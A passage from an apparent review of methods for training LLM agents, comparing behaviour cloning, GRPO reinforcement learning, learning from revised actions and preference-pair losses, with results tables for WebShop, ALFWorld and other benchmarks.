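The smaller agent in *WebAgent-R1* got stuck in this way. Without cloning, it started at 6.1% and became slightly worse during reinforcement learning. It often wrote incomplete commands, such as a click with no target element, so it rarely earned a reward. In *AgentGym-RL*, the 7-billion-parameter agent scored zero on ScienceWorld's chemical-mixing tasks both before and after training. OpenAI's o3 solved 40% of them, so they were possible, although the scores suggest there were only five.

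A low starting score doesn't always stop an agent from learning. When Zhang, Chen and colleagues trained models in WebShop without cloning an expert first, Llama-3.1-8B barely improved, but Qwen2.5-7B rose from 0.8% to 64.8%. Rare successes were evidently enough for Qwen to start learning. Both models did much better if they had cloned an expert first, and better still after Early Experience.

| Training before GRPO | WebShop, Llama | WebShop, Qwen | ALFWorld, Llama | ALFWorld, Qwen |
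|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 64.8% | 83.6% | 77.6% |
| Cloning | 80.5% | 84.4% | 93.8% | 91.4% |
| World modelling and cloning | 91.4% | 91.4% | 97.7% | 96.9% |
| Self-reflection | 89.8% | 89.8% | 98.5% | 97.7% |

World modelling seems to help less without expert demonstrations. In *Counterfactual Distillation*, Ge, Fu and colleagues (2026) reimplemented it using the model's own interactions, then trained with GRPO. They tested two models in four environments, and this did better than GRPO alone in three of the eight model-environment pairs and worse in the other five. It helped both models in ALFWorld and hurt both in WebShop. Part of the original benefit may therefore come from starting from states an expert reached, which are often further into a task than an untrained agent gets.

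A clone that scores higher before reinforcement learning may not score higher afterwards. In *WebAgent-R1*, also teaching the clone long written reasoning raised its initial score from 20.0% to 24.5%, but after reinforcement learning it reached 30.3%, compared with 33.9% for the ordinary clone. The researchers suspect that the fixed reasoning patterns limited what it tried. The final difference is only about six tasks, though, so chance could explain it.

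Developers can also make early practice easier by limiting the number of turns an agent can take. In the search tasks of *AgentGym-RL*, agents allowed ten turns improved quickly before their performance collapsed, while those allowed five improved more steadily but had a lower ceiling. Starting with a low limit and raising it in stages worked best. In ScienceWorld, this schedule raised the final score from 50.5% to 57.0%.

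Recent training recipes for working agents, such as those for TRACE and NVIDIA's Nemotron models, follow the same order, while Motif 3 uses corrected failures as further SFT data.

### Does cloning memorise while reinforcement learning generalises?

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, a 2025 paper by Chu, Zhai and colleagues, makes this claim in its title. Zhang, Chen and colleagues cite it in arguing that cloned agents are brittle in unfamiliar situations. Their own cloned agent scored 17 points lower in ALFWorld when the test tasks differed from those in training. The mathematics results are consistent with this, since models trained only on correct solutions also learned irrelevant steps that happened to appear in them.

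But such comparisons often change the data along with the training method. A clone trains on one expert's runs, while an agent in reinforcement learning trains on many of its own attempts, including failures. Early Experience uses the same kind of loss as cloning, yet with Llama-3.1-8B, its world modelling recovered almost 15 of those 17 points. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* also suggests that a narrow data set can cause what looks like a weakness of SFT.

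Reinforcement learning doesn't always generalise either. Ge and colleagues trained models on competitive programming problems and then tested them on MBPP, a different set of programming tasks. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 4.2 points lower after GRPO than before training. Their own method, SFT on actions the model has revised, raised the model's score.

In that method, the agent reviews its attempt, identifies a bad decision and writes down a lesson. It then returns to that point and tries again with the lesson in its context. SFT then trains the model to take the revised action without the lesson. The method also trains on successful attempts so that the model keeps its existing abilities. It needs an environment that can return to an earlier state, but it doesn't need an expert or a loss term that penalizes the original action.

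Researchers also dispute whether reinforcement learning teaches a model anything new or only makes its existing solutions more frequent. Ge and colleagues compared success on a single attempt with the chance of at least one success in 128 attempts. If the model only produces existing solutions more often, single-attempt success should rise much more than success within 128 attempts. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B in the first two environments and Qwen2.5-72B in the third.

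| Environment and measure | Untrained | GRPO | GRPO, then learning from revised actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop, one attempt | 0.05% | 67.5% | 66.5% |
| WebShop, 128 attempts | 5.2% | 85.4% | 89.2% |
| ALFWorld, one attempt | 26.1% | 69.5% | 67.5% |
| ALFWorld, 128 attempts | 78.6% | 91.4% | 94.3% |
| Competitive programming, one attempt | 10.0% | 20.5% | 17.1% |
| Competitive programming, 128 attempts | 33.9% | 37.0% | 47.9% |

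In competitive programming, GRPO doubled the success rate on single attempts but added only three points when the model had 128 attempts. This supports the view that GRPO mostly made the model produce solutions it could already find more often. On WebShop, however, the untrained model solved only 5.2% of tasks even with 128 attempts, while the trained model solved 67.5% with one. GRPO must have done more in this case than favour solutions the model already produced fairly often, although some of the gain could come from learning the environment's command format.

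Learning from revised actions increased the number of tasks the agent could solve at all, but sometimes slightly lowered its success rate on single attempts. Alternating it with GRPO improved both measures. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, this combination solved 78.7% of tasks on the first attempt, compared with 70.7% for GRPO alone. The GRPO-only agent had the same number of GRPO steps but no revision cycles, so some of the difference may come from extra practice. Even so, the agent learned something from its experience that it had not learned from rewards alone.

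### Do preference pairs help once an agent has rewards?

Zhang, Shi and colleagues tested this directly by adding a preference loss to GraphGPO. They took the preference pairs from attempts the agent had already made for reinforcement learning, so it didn't need to make any more.

The agent attempts each task eight times, and the method divides the attempts into two groups of four. Within one group, it looks for two attempts that reached a similar situation and then took different actions. A situation includes the agent's progress as well as its surroundings, so in ALFWorld, visiting a worktop before finding the target object is different from returning to it after moving the object. The method then compares the two actions using the other group. If attempts there that took the first action in that situation succeeded more often than those that took the second, the first is labelled as preferred.

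For each pair, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{pair}} = -c\,\log\sigma(d^+ - d^-)$$

where $d^+$ and $d^-$ are the average changes in log-probability per token for the preferred and rejected responses since the agent made the attempts. This resembles DPO with the reference policy updated every time the agent collects new data. The weight $c$ is larger when the difference in success is greater and more attempts support it.

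| Model and environment | GraphGPO | GraphGPO with preference pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, ALFWorld | 92.6% | 93.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ALFWorld | 94.8% | 96.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, WebShop | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, WebShop | 80.7% | 81.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, WebShop | 78.2% | 82.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, WebShop | 79.7% | 84.8% |

The gains with Qwen2.5 are no larger than the usual variation between training runs. The Qwen3 results are more convincing because each model improved in all three paired runs. In a separate test with the smallest model, removing only the preference loss lowered success by 1.4 points in WebShop and 0.8 points in ALFWorld, but each score came from a single run.

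In WebShop, the preference method also had information that plain GraphGPO lacked, because it used the shop's scoring program to measure progress even before the agent bought anything. Some of the improvement could come from this information rather than from comparing actions. However, when the researchers gave the smallest model the same kind of information as extra rewards, it reached only 69.8%, compared with 78.1% for the preference method in the same set of runs.

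Usable pairs were scarce. Across three WebShop runs with the smallest model, the method found 1,990 pairs in 750 updates, fewer than three per update, although each update used 128 attempts. Almost a third of the updates produced none. In 78% of the pairs, only one attempt in the other group supported the less common action, so many labels depended partly on luck. Still, when the two attempts in a pair had different results, the preferred action came from the successful one in 1,093 cases and from the failed one in only 124.
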